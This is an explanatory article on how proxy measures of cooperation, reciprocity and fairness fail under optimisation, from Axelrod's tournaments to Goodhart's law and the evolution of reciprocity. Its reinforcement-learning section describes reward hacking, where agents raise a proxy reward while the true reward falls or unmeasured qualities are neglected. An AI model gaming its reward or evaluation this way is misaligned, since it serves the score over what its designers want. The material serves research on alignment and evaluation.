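# How proxy measures of cooperation and fairness fail under optimisation in multi-agent systems

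## What are proxy measures of cooperation and fairness?

A proxy measure is a quantity that people record in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. For example, exam marks are a proxy for learning, and waiting times are a proxy for the quality of a hospital. Proxies are important in the study of multi-agent systems, which are groups of agents whose choices affect one another's results. An agent can be a person, a firm, an animal, a trading program or a large language model that takes actions. People who design or study such a group usually want its members to do well, share the gains fairly and do no serious harm to each other or anyone else. Researchers cannot read these outcomes directly from a log of the agents' moves, so they use it to measure how often the agents cooperated, whether they returned favours and how far apart their earnings ended up.

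A proxy is a measurable quantity or rule of conduct that people use in place of the outcome they want, which is the target. The difference does not matter while the two move together. However, a proxy tends to stop tracking its target under optimisation, which means any process that favours higher scores, such as learning, training, evolution, deliberate choice or selection by a designer. This tendency is called Goodhart's law.

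### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on cooperation is based on a two-player game in which each player must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) used payoffs that most later work has kept. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each.

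In a social dilemma, each agent gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off when everyone makes it. For example, two players might each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If you expect your partner to cooperate, you earn 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If you expect your partner to defect, you earn 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. You do better by defecting in both cases, and your partner can reason the same way, so you each finish with 1 point when you could each have had 3. Axelrod's everyday example is two countries with tariffs on each other's goods. Both would gain if both tariffs were removed, yet each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does.

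Other payoffs would also work if they met two conditions. T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, give the conditions as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. Without the second condition, which here is 6 > 5, the players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

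Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 3 points to 5 by defecting. A Nash equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it is not necessarily a good outcome.

### Repetition and tit-for-tat

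Repeated meetings can give two players a reason to cooperate, but only if neither knows which round will be the last. If both know, they defect in the final round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Since both can foresee this, nothing they do in the round before can change it, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

For games without a known end, Axelrod gives each round a weight w relative to the one before, because the players may not meet again and because people value later payoffs less. One point in every round is then worth 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w) in total. At w = 0.9, this total is 10 points, so unbroken mutual cooperation at 3 points a round is worth 30.

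A strategy in the repeated game is a full rule for what to do after any history of play. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the previous round. Against tit-for-tat, at w = 0.9, a player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, worth 14 in all. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 26. Steady cooperation is worth 30. Axelrod proved that if neither of these two alternatives does better than cooperation against tit-for-tat, no other strategy can. With the standard payoffs, this condition holds whenever w is at least two thirds, and two players who both use tit-for-tat are then in a cooperative Nash equilibrium.

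The players could also be stuck in mutual defection. If everyone always defects, a single player gains nothing by cooperating, whatever the value of w. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely. When the future counts for enough, no single strategy is best against all partners. The best reply to someone who always defects is to always defect, but the best reply to someone who cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards is to never defect. How well a strategy does therefore depends on the partners' strategies, which makes it hard to identify good conduct from an agent's behaviour alone.

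### Targets and the measures that stand in for them

People use the word "cooperation" for at least four targets. The first is the players' welfare, meaning the sum of their payoffs. The second is the welfare of everyone affected, including people who make no moves in the game but live with its results. Axelrod was explicit that these two can conflict. Two firms that both keep their prices high are cooperating in the game's sense, at their customers' expense, and he noted that most corruption is also cooperation that its participants welcome. The third target is a fair division of what the players earn, though people disagree about whether a fair split is equal, proportional to contributions or based on need. The fourth is safety, meaning the avoidance of serious harm. Two rival states might do well on average for decades while running a risk of war that neither would accept if it knew the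 odds.

The most common proxy for all of these is the cooperation rate, the share of moves labelled "cooperate". In the two-player game, it plausibly tracks the players' welfare. When one of two defectors switches to cooperation, their joint payoff rises from 2 to 5, and when the other follows, it rises to 6. The rate is a less reliable measure of the players' character. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes an experiment from the 1960s that compared seven versions of the dilemma with different payoffs. Cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4%, so a low rate may reflect the payoffs as much as the players' character.

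Measures of reciprocity use the pattern of moves instead of their number. An agent reciprocates when it answers help with help and harm with harm. In direct reciprocity it responds to how its partner treated it, and in indirect reciprocity to how its partner treated others. Reciprocity is easy to estimate from a record of play. Knight and colleagues, for a different purpose, computed how often an agent cooperates after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Tit-for-tat always cooperates if its partner cooperated in that round and never does if its partner defected, whatever its own move was.

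People often use readiness to retaliate, the hostile side of reciprocity, as a proxy for safety, reasoning that nobody attacks an agent who is sure to hit back. Axelrod gives an example from the trenches of the First World War, where opposing units on quiet stretches of the front came to leave each other alone. A British officer who took over a sector from the French learned that they had fired two shots for every one the Germans fired, but never fired first. The arrangement kept men alive on both sides, against the orders of both high commands.

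A reputation score is a record of an agent's past conduct that strangers consult before deciding how to treat it, as buyers consult an online seller's ratings. States also judge each other by reputation, but without a written score. Axelrod observed that when Britain retook the Falkland Islands after Argentina's invasion, Spain could draw conclusions about Britain's commitment to Gibraltar.

Two more proxies are common in research on learning agents, where the experimenter can see every payoff. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to control agents in small simulated worlds. In one world, agents gather apples and can fire a beam that puts a rival out of play for 25 steps. Gallego scored the results on measures from Julien Perolat and colleagues (2017), including an equality index, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and falls as their payoffs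 become less equal, and "peace", the average number of agents still in play at each step. Peace measures the absence of conflict, so a group that stood still and gathered nothing would get the maximum peace score.

Researchers use these proxies for three reasons. First, they are convenient, since anyone with a log of moves can count defections. Second, most of them let researchers put off arguments about values. In Axelrod's example, a journalist gets inside stories from an official and repays them with favourable coverage. These benefits have no common unit, so there is no obvious way to measure the pair's joint welfare, but an observer can still count how often each kept to the bargain. The equality index lacks this advantage because it requires payoffs in comparable units and assumes that equal is fair. Third, several of these proxies did go together with good results in the setting where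 researchers first studied them closely.

### The computer tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a tournament for which Axelrod invited specialists in game theory to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The fourteen entries came from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology. Each entry played games of 200 moves against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the entry with the highest average score won. Two players who always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two who never cooperated would get 200 each.

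Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, the shortest program entered, won with an average of 504 points. The top eight entries were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a strategy that is never the first to defect, except possibly in the last moves. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the other entries averaged 401.

Axelrod sent a full analysis of these results to everyone who wished to enter a second tournament. It drew 62 entries from six countries, and each game had a small chance of ending after any move, so nobody could plan for the last move. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again. Tit-for-two-tats, a more forgiving strategy that defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament had anyone entered it. It came twenty-fourth in the second because some entrants had written programs to exploit forgiving opponents.

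Axelrod attributed the success of tit-for-tat to four properties. It is nice, which keeps it out of unnecessary conflict. It is retaliatory, which discourages the other side from defecting. It is forgiving, returning to cooperation after a single punishment. It is also clear, so a partner can soon work out what it is doing and see that cooperation is the best reply.

Axelrod himself went on to treat reciprocity as a standard of conduct, with some hesitation. He considered whether morality might call for unconditional cooperation, as the Golden Rule seems to, but objected that this rewards exploiters and leaves other people to deal with them later. Tit-for-tat can be called fair because it never defects more often than its partner, and so never earns more than its partner in any game. Axelrod saw in this an insistence on "no more than equity". He also argued that a community of reciprocators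 can police itself, which makes the strategy safe, because an exploiter among them gains nothing worth imitating. He granted that an eye for an eye is rough justice, and reported that an educational psychologist, on hearing of the results, recommended teaching reciprocity in schools.

Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol Rapoport, who wrote the winning program, tit-for-tat) and colleagues found that social scientists had repeated the advice from Axelrod's two tournaments in hundreds of publications over more than thirty years. They objected that Axelrod had never defined "effective". He ranked programs by total points. If he had counted how many opponents each program outscored, tit-for-tat would have come last, with none, and across the first tournament the two rankings had no detectable correlation. They also rescored the same games as a two-stage contest, with three groups of five and a final among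 the group winners, for every possible way of forming the groups. Tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, and another "nice" program, meaning one that never defects first, won 30%. The eight nice programs together still took 99.7% of the victories, so the case for never defecting first held up much better than the case for tit-for-tat in particular.

Tit-for-tat has done worse in larger tournaments. In a tournament of 204 strategies that Knight and colleagues ran, it ranked 69th by score. A program that always defects outscored its opponent in 93% of its matches but finished second from bottom overall. *A new preprint* (2025), a post announcing a rerun of Axelrod's second tournament with many more strategies, reports that the best of his original entries came 16th. Researchers had trained almost all of the fifteen strategies above it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour towards whatever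 earns a higher score.

### Three pairings

The measures can conflict even when nobody is trying to raise any of them. The table gives per-round averages over many rounds of the standard game for players who follow fixed rules and never react to each other.

| Pairing | Cooperation rate | Gap between the two payoffs | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unconditional cooperators | 100% | 0 | 6 |
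| Two unconditional defectors | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| A defector against a cooperator | 50% | 5 | 5 |

The payoff gap is the same for two defectors as for two cooperators, although the defectors earn only a third as much. It also ranks the defectors above the mixed pair, which earns more than twice as much in total. Someone concerned with the worse-off player might accept that ranking, since the exploited cooperator gets nothing and a defector paired with another defector gets 1 point. The cooperation rate ranks the pairs in the same order as total payoff, but the mixed pair's 50% doesn't show that one player made all of the cooperative moves and the other took all of the points. The table leaves out anyone outside the pair. If the players are two firms and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, mutual cooperation may be the worst of the three outcomes for their customers.

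## Why does optimising a proxy break it, and what do several agents add?

In the three pairings above, the payoff gap gave two defectors the same score as two cooperators, although nobody had tried to improve the score. Goodhart's law describes what happens when somebody does. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a government may notice that a measure of bank assets moves with the wider economy, and try to steer the economy by controlling that measure. Banks and traders then change what they do, and the old pattern breaks.

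Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart described a tendency in statistical patterns, while the popular version makes the stronger claim that every measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Later mathematical work supports Goodhart's weaker claim. Some proxies stay useful however hard people select on them, some stop helping, and some do harm.

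### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms that often occur together.

Regressional failure happens because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Suppose a designer tests a hundred agents in short games and keeps the one that cooperated most. That agent is probably more cooperative than average, but it probably also met partners that were easy to cooperate with.

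In extremal failure, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Among groups that gather apples in Gallego's simulated worlds, those that fire fewer beams at each other may well gather more. But a designer who keeps selecting for a higher "peace" score could end up with the idle group, which gets the maximum score.

Causal failure comes from acting on the system. Suppose traders who exchange friendly messages before a deal also tend to honour it, because goodwill leads to both. If a platform makes the messages compulsory, it will get more of them without increasing goodwill. Even someone who understands the system correctly can cause this failure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a regulator uses a good model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind.

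Adversarial failure requires other agents with goals of their own. If a platform rewards traders for completed deals, two of them can sell the same item back and forth. In the usual story of this failure, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as possibly untrue.

### How much of a high score is real?

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let G be the average number of points that an agent's partners would earn over a very long run, which is the target. Let M be their average in a short trial, which is the proxy. The two differ by luck, such as which partners the agent happened to meet, so M = G + noise. Suppose G and the noise are independent, both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the noise averages zero. The expected target for an agent with score M is then:

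expected G = average G + s × (M − average M), where s = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

Var means variance, which measures how widely a quantity is spread. When the two variances are equal, s is one half, so on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the average is real and half is luck. If the average agent scores 2 and one agent scores 3, the best estimate of that agent's true value is 2.5. If the designer makes the trial three times as long, and luck in each round is independent of luck in the others, the variance of the noise falls to a third. On average, three quarters of the excess is then real, and the estimate rises to 2.75.

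Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this shortfall. But when the target and the measurement error are normally distributed, the shortfall is the only problem. If their variances are equal, every extra point of M still adds half a point to the expected target, however high the score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi extended the normal case to correlated targets and errors. As long as the target varies more than the error, the expected target rises with the cut-off. The correlation between score and target among those above the cut-off shrinks towards zero. They call this "benign" because the agents who pass a very high cut-off are all good, although you can no longer tell from their scores which of them is best.

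### When more selection makes things worse

The outlook is worse if the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal curve. Suppose half of all agents are helpful, with G = 1, and half are not, with G = 0. The noise is always at least 1, and it exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. If a designer accepts every agent with a score of at least 2, 89% of those accepted are helpful. The share falls to 70% at a cut-off of 4, 57% at 11 and 51% at 101, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

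To score 11, a helpful agent needs 10 points of luck and an unhelpful agent needs 11. Under this distribution, 11 points of luck are three quarters as common as 10, so being helpful makes little difference to which agents get through. If luck were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, 11 points would be tens of thousands of times rarer than 10, and nearly every agent that got through would be helpful.

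El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved a more general version. They assumed a target spread evenly between 0 and 1, and noise that is independent of the target and follows a power law (a common heavy-tailed distribution) with finite variance. As the cut-off rises, the expected target first increases, then falls back to its value without selection. Among the top scorers, score and target become negatively correlated. With exponential noise, which has a thinner tail, the expected target levels off instead of falling. If the target itself follows a power law with a heavier tail than the noise, the proxy works very well among the top scorers.

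El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough guide for heavy-tailed noise. If proxy and target have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

The power-law theorem does not apply to a cooperation rate if the target is bounded, because the rate cannot go above 100% and so the error is bounded too. The theorem could apply to totals with no upper limit, such as the number of favours an agent has done or good ratings it has received.

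Selecting on a proxy can do harm if the proxy's errors depend on the target, whereas independent errors at worst make selection useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the worst candidates have the most extreme errors, and the expected target falls without limit as the cut-off rises. In 2025 Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a case in which the target cannot go below zero and low values of it come with large errors, as they would if the least helpful agents worked hardest at looking helpful. Selection then drives the expected target down to zero. It falls faster when the noise has a lighter tail, which complicates the earlier conclusion that heavy tails are the main danger. A designer therefore needs to know which agents have the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

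### Results from reinforcement learning

The calculations so far describe choosing from a fixed set of candidates, whereas reinforcement learning changes a single agent step by step. Two results from 2022 and 2023 cover much of what researchers knew about proxies in this setting.

Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) studied when a proxy is "hackable", meaning that some change in behaviour would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) summarises the 2022 finding that, in any environment and for any true reward, nobody can design a non-trivial proxy that is guaranteed to be unhackable. A proxy that gives every behaviour the same score, for example, is trivial.

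Karwowski and colleagues help explain this with geometry. They represent each policy, an agent's rule for choosing actions, as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. All the possible points together form a solid with flat faces, usually in many more than three dimensions. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, some move in the space raises one and lowers the other, though training may never make that move.

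Training usually starts from a point inside the solid and moves in the direction that increases the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it can only continue along that face, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The path changes direction again at each new face, and any of these changes could make the true reward start to fall, so a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues. It is also more likely when the angle is large.

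To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as training optimised the proxy, which is the pattern Goodhart's law describes.

They also derived a rule for stopping in time. The designer first sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step, the rule divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy has moved, and stops training when the result drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. At that point, the path has turned so far from the proxy's direction that a true reward within the angle θ might be falling. The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on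 the environment. If the real angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as training with no rule.

In a March 2026 preprint, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang argue that gaming is a structural result of optimisation, not a bug that engineers can fix. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than the designer would want. For example, an agent evaluated on how it treats its partner, but not on how it treats bystanders, will put too little effort into avoiding harm to bystanders. As Wang and Huang acknowledge, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had already shown in 1991 that workers move effort towards tasks that are easy to measure.

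Their newer argument is about agents that use tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If a fixed share of these pairs creates a new quality to check, and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that evaluators cover shrinks towards zero. This conclusion depends heavily on the share of pairs staying fixed. If most tools in a large collection don't interact, the number of qualities to check grows much more slowly.

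Wang and Huang's claim that distortion is inevitable does not contradict the 19.3% figure. They compared an agent's use of effort with the ideal use of the same effort, while Karwowski and colleagues counted the cases where further training lowered the true reward from its peak. An agent can fall short of the ideal throughout training and still keep improving.

### Five failures that need more than one agent

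These theorems treat the agent's surroundings as fixed, but other agents adapt. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple case in which a program recommended items to a user whose tastes drifted towards what it showed them. The measure of the program's quality was correct except that it underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, but the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 for true satisfaction, while the best available version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the example as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about real systems.

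*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) lists five failures that depend on other agents. In each, an agent that could have done well harms its own goal because of what others do. This definition excludes cases where the agents do well at the expense of outsiders.

In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that none of them could have caused alone. Suppose a fish population collapses if the total catch goes above 100 tonnes a year, and four villages each catch 30 tonnes, for a total of 120. Each village is far below the limit and sees only its own waters. Manheim gives a real example in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

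A coordination failure is a clash between agents whose goals are compatible. In Manheim's model, agents bid for shares of a resource and then use their remaining money to exploit it. Suppose two agents have 10 units of money each and receive shares in proportion to their bids. If both bid 1, they each get half the resource and have 9 units left. If both bid 5, they still get half each but have only 5 units left. Manheim compares this to scientists who spend so much effort on applying for grants that less research gets done. Agents can waste money this way even if they all want the same result, unlike team members who each gain by leaving the work to others.

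In adversarial misalignment, one agent understands how another makes decisions and looks for cases that the other handles badly. Some electricity markets set prices with a known optimisation method. Manheim describes how the owner of power lines or power plants can schedule maintenance so that this method produces prices in its favour, as the energy company Enron legally did. An agent that knows its partner always returns favours can exploit that rule in a similar way.

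Input spoofing and filtering corrupt the evidence an agent learns from. Spoofing adds false evidence, such as fake reviews or stock orders that a trader intends to cancel at once. Filtering hides true evidence, for example by discouraging dissatisfied customers from leaving reviews. Filtering can work even where nobody can forge records.

Goal co-option happens when an opponent controls a system the agent runs on or relies on. The opponent can then rewrite the agent's reward, intercept its output or change the data it learns from. For example, someone with access to a log of moves could relabel defections as cooperation, and an agent trained on the log would learn to defect.

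Manheim supports this list with toy models and scattered examples, which show that these failures can happen but not how often they do. In 2019 he judged that the failures seen until then had done little damage, but he expected worse ones as agents became more sophisticated.

### Why mild optimisation can be enough

In the fishing example, no village optimises hard. The danger depends on their combined catch, which might still be too high if a designer limited how hard each village could optimise. Manheim similarly argues that having an agent settle for a good result instead of the best one can keep it from accidentally over-optimising, but does not protect against failures that come from agents' interactions.

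An agent's score can also change because its partners change, even if the agent follows the same rule. A tit-for-tat player cooperates 100% of the time with partners who always cooperate. In a ten-round game against a partner who always defects, it cooperates only in the first round, for a rate of 10%. A designer who learned to interpret the rate in a friendly population will therefore misread it after the other agents have changed. The early-stopping rule has the same weakness, because the partners' behaviour is part of the environment in which the designer estimated the angle θ.

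An agent could in principle avoid these mistakes by predicting what the others will do, but the number of possibilities grows very quickly with each added agent. By Manheim's count, a hand of Texas hold 'em poker without betting has about 2.8 trillion possible situations with two players and 3.3 quadrillion with three. Betting adds more, since each player must also interpret the others' bets, which may be bluffs. In practice, every agent uses a simplified model of the others, which becomes outdated as they learn.

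### The debate over "proxy failure"

A population's scores can also drift upwards when none of its members is trying to raise them. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that the same process, which it calls proxy failure, occurs in governments, markets, brains and evolution. Its opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials tried to reduce the number of rats by paying a bounty for their tails. Residents cut off tails and let the rats go, and some bred rats for their tails.

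In their terms, a regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others. Both conditions are easy to meet with a cooperation rate. An agent can raise its rate by helping more, but also by choosing easy partners or making low-effort moves that count as cooperative. Nobody has to intend this. If agents vary at random and those with higher scores spread, the easier methods will sooner or later emerge.

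John and colleagues say that the pressure does not always lead to failure. A signal that an agent cannot fake remains reliable. Some scores rise for everyone but still rank people correctly, as can happen when school grades inflate. John and colleagues also treat adversarial failure as a special case of causal failure, because in both, someone's action changes the link between the proxy and the goal. This explanation is reasonable, but a designer still needs to distinguish the two, because an adversary will also respond to the next rule.

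Several of the 20 commentaries published with the article disputed whose goal should count. Nonacs argued that a peahen's true goal is successful offspring, so a peacock's large tail can serve that goal even if it is a poor signal of health, because sons with attractive tails are successful. Pernu observed that addiction is a success for the brain's dopamine system. John and colleagues replied that a proxy fails only relative to a stated regulator, goal and agent. Likewise, when two firms cooperate to keep their prices high, whether the cooperation rate has failed as a proxy depends on whether the target includes their customers' welfare.

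Other commentators, including Kapeller and colleagues, pointed out that a proxy can be poor from the start. John and colleagues accepted this and now distinguish open failure, which has causes outside the optimisation, from closed failure, in which optimisation makes the proxy worse. The payoff gap's ranking of two defectors level with two cooperators is an example of open failure. Relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse.

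Accounts also differ on whether competition limits the damage. John and colleagues argue that it does when it acts on the regulator. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong numbers will eventually go bankrupt if it remains unprofitable, while a public institution under less pressure can keep using a bad measure for a long time. In a commentary, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues warn against relying on a single global proxy, which suggests that using several measures would be safer. However, competition between proxies may not favour the accurate ones. George Ainslie argues that proxies in the mind can compete like unbacked currencies, and survive because they are clear and distinctive rather than because they predict anything. Higgins and colleagues describe something similar in psychology, where easily reported test scores displace more carefully validated measures.

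## Does reciprocity still lead to good outcomes when agents err and adapt?

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments under favourable conditions, in which every move reached the opponent unaltered and no entrant could switch programs partway through. Outside a tournament, agents make mistakes and change how they behave. A payment can arrive late because of a bank fault, and a trader can copy a competitor who seems to be doing better. Such mistakes and changes can each lead a group of reciprocators away from mutual benefit, even if nobody intends to cheat.

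### What one mistake does

Suppose two tit-for-tat players, Ann and Bob, have been cooperating, and Ann defects once by mistake. She gets 5 points and Bob gets 0. In the next round Bob copies her defection while Ann copies his cooperation, so Bob gets 5 and Ann gets 0. They keep alternating, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they earned by cooperating.

A second mistake ends the alternation. If the player due to defect cooperates instead, both have just cooperated, so they return to steady cooperation. If the player due to cooperate defects instead, both have just defected, so they keep defecting for 1 point each a round until another mistake restarts the alternation.

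Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, gives the standard way to calculate a long-run average for such players. It treats play as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of each next result depend only on the current one. Let each player make a mistake with a small probability ε in each round, and ignore the very rare rounds with two mistakes. A mistake by either player ends mutual cooperation or mutual defection and starts the alternation, which happens with probability 2ε. During the alternation, one player's mistake leads to mutual cooperation and the other's leads to mutual defection, each with probability ε. In the long run, the moves into and out of each pattern must balance:

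2ε × (share of rounds in mutual cooperation) = ε × (share in alternation)

2ε × (share of rounds in mutual defection) = ε × (share in alternation)

The pair therefore spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player's average is:

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Two players who tossed a coin for every move would also average 2.25. The error rate ε cancels out, so rarer mistakes delay the decline but don't change the eventual average. If each player errs once in 1,000 moves, the first mistake comes after about 500 rounds on average, so the problem probably won't show up in a short trial.

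Ann and Bob still copy each other's last move in nearly every round. They would score almost perfectly on a measure of reciprocity, although they have lost a quarter of their payoff.

### Rules that forgive

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability x after the partner defects. Choosing x is difficult because a partner can take advantage of too much forgiveness.

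Consider a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating. When this partner defects, it gets 5 points, because generous tit-for-tat is responding to its earlier cooperation. When it cooperates, it gets 3 points with probability x and otherwise 0. Its average is (5 + 3x)/2, which is no better than steady cooperation as long as x is at most 1/3. A partner who always defects gets 5 points with probability x and otherwise 1, for an average of 1 + 4x. This is no better than 3 as long as x is at most 1/2. Both conditions must hold, so the limit for any payoffs is:

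x ≤ min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

With the standard payoffs, the limit is 1/3. If two players forgive a third of defections, a single mistake leads to two further defections on average, and the pair loses about 3 points in total. With one mistake per 100 moves, each player averages about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for tit-for-tat. The generous player does worse against a constant defector, averaging 0.67 points instead of 1. But someone who selected agents for how strictly they repay defection would choose tit-for-tat over the generous version, even though tit-for-tat agents earn less with each other.

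Another rule, called "win-stay, lose-shift", repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. The table shows how two pairs play after the first player in each defects by mistake, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay, lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | D, C | D, C |
| 1 round later | C, D | D, D |
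| 2 rounds later | D, C | C, C |
| 3 rounds later | C, D | C, C |

After a mistake, two win-stay, lose-shift players need one round of mutual defection to recover. The rule is weak against a constant defector because it keeps switching back to cooperation. The defector gets 5 and 1 in turn, for an average of 3. Two win-stay, lose-shift players also average 3 each without mistakes, and slightly less with them. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) likewise describes win-stay, lose-shift as better than tit-for-tat when players err, but still open to invasion by defectors.

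The kind of forgiveness that evolves depends on the order of moves. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that cooperative players evolve traits of win-stay, lose-shift when they move at the same time, and traits of generous tit-for-tat and a related rule when they take turns. Cooperation is also more common when players move at the same time.

Forgiveness has limits if mistakes are frequent. Li, Nath and Al-amin (2026), in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, simulated populations of 100 agents with the standard payoffs and a 2% chance of error on each move. The cooperation rate settled at about 81%. Strategies that remember two rounds, including the forgiving tit-for-two-tats, made up 61% of the population. Cooperation survived error rates up to about 15% but collapsed above that, because a partner's move then gives little information about what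 the partner meant to do.

### How reciprocators lose their defences

A population can also lose cooperation even when no player makes mistakes. Tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators always cooperate with each other, so both earn 3 points a round. Selection favours neither, and their shares of the population change by chance (neutral drift). *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) adds that tit-for-tat may be at a disadvantage, since a more complicated rule can take more resources to follow.

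Drift matters because unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit. In the earlier tit-for-tat example, where the weight on future rounds is w = 0.9, a constant defector earns 14 points from a tit-for-tat player and 50 from an unconditional cooperator. The cooperative players earn 30 from each other. If a fraction a of the cooperative players cooperates unconditionally, the first defector averages 14(1 − a) + 50a, which is more than 30 once a exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. Defectors then multiply at the unconditional cooperators' expense. If those cooperators die out, tit-for-tat can still beat the defectors as long as it makes up more than about 6% of the remaining population, but below that share defection takes over.

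Until the first defector arrives, the cooperation rate is 100% and everyone earns the same. The group's record of play contains no warning, because the two kinds of player behave differently only towards someone who defects. Better classifiers do not remove this difficulty. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to recognise tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection from sequences of moves, but the first three leave the same record if neither player ever defects.

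García and van Veelen call this route an indirect invasion. Defectors cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players directly, but they can once a harmless newcomer has spread. The same process can bring cooperation back. In a population of constant defectors, "suspicious" tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner, does exactly as well as everyone else, so it can spread by chance. A third strategy, which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner, can establish cooperation with these suspicious players from the second round. At w = 0.9, this third strategy has an advantage once the suspicious players make up just over 10% of the population.

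In earlier mathematical work, García and van Veelen showed that indirect invasion is possible from every Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, provided that the game is likely enough to continue and players can use any strategy, however sophisticated. In the 2018 paper, they simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players with strategies of unlimited length. A player who defected on a cooperator got 4 points instead of the usual 5. Both populations moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection.

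Some strategies seem stable only because a model leaves out new strategies that would undermine them. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a stable population built around a forgiving strategy, but attributes the stability partly to the model's restricted set of strategies.

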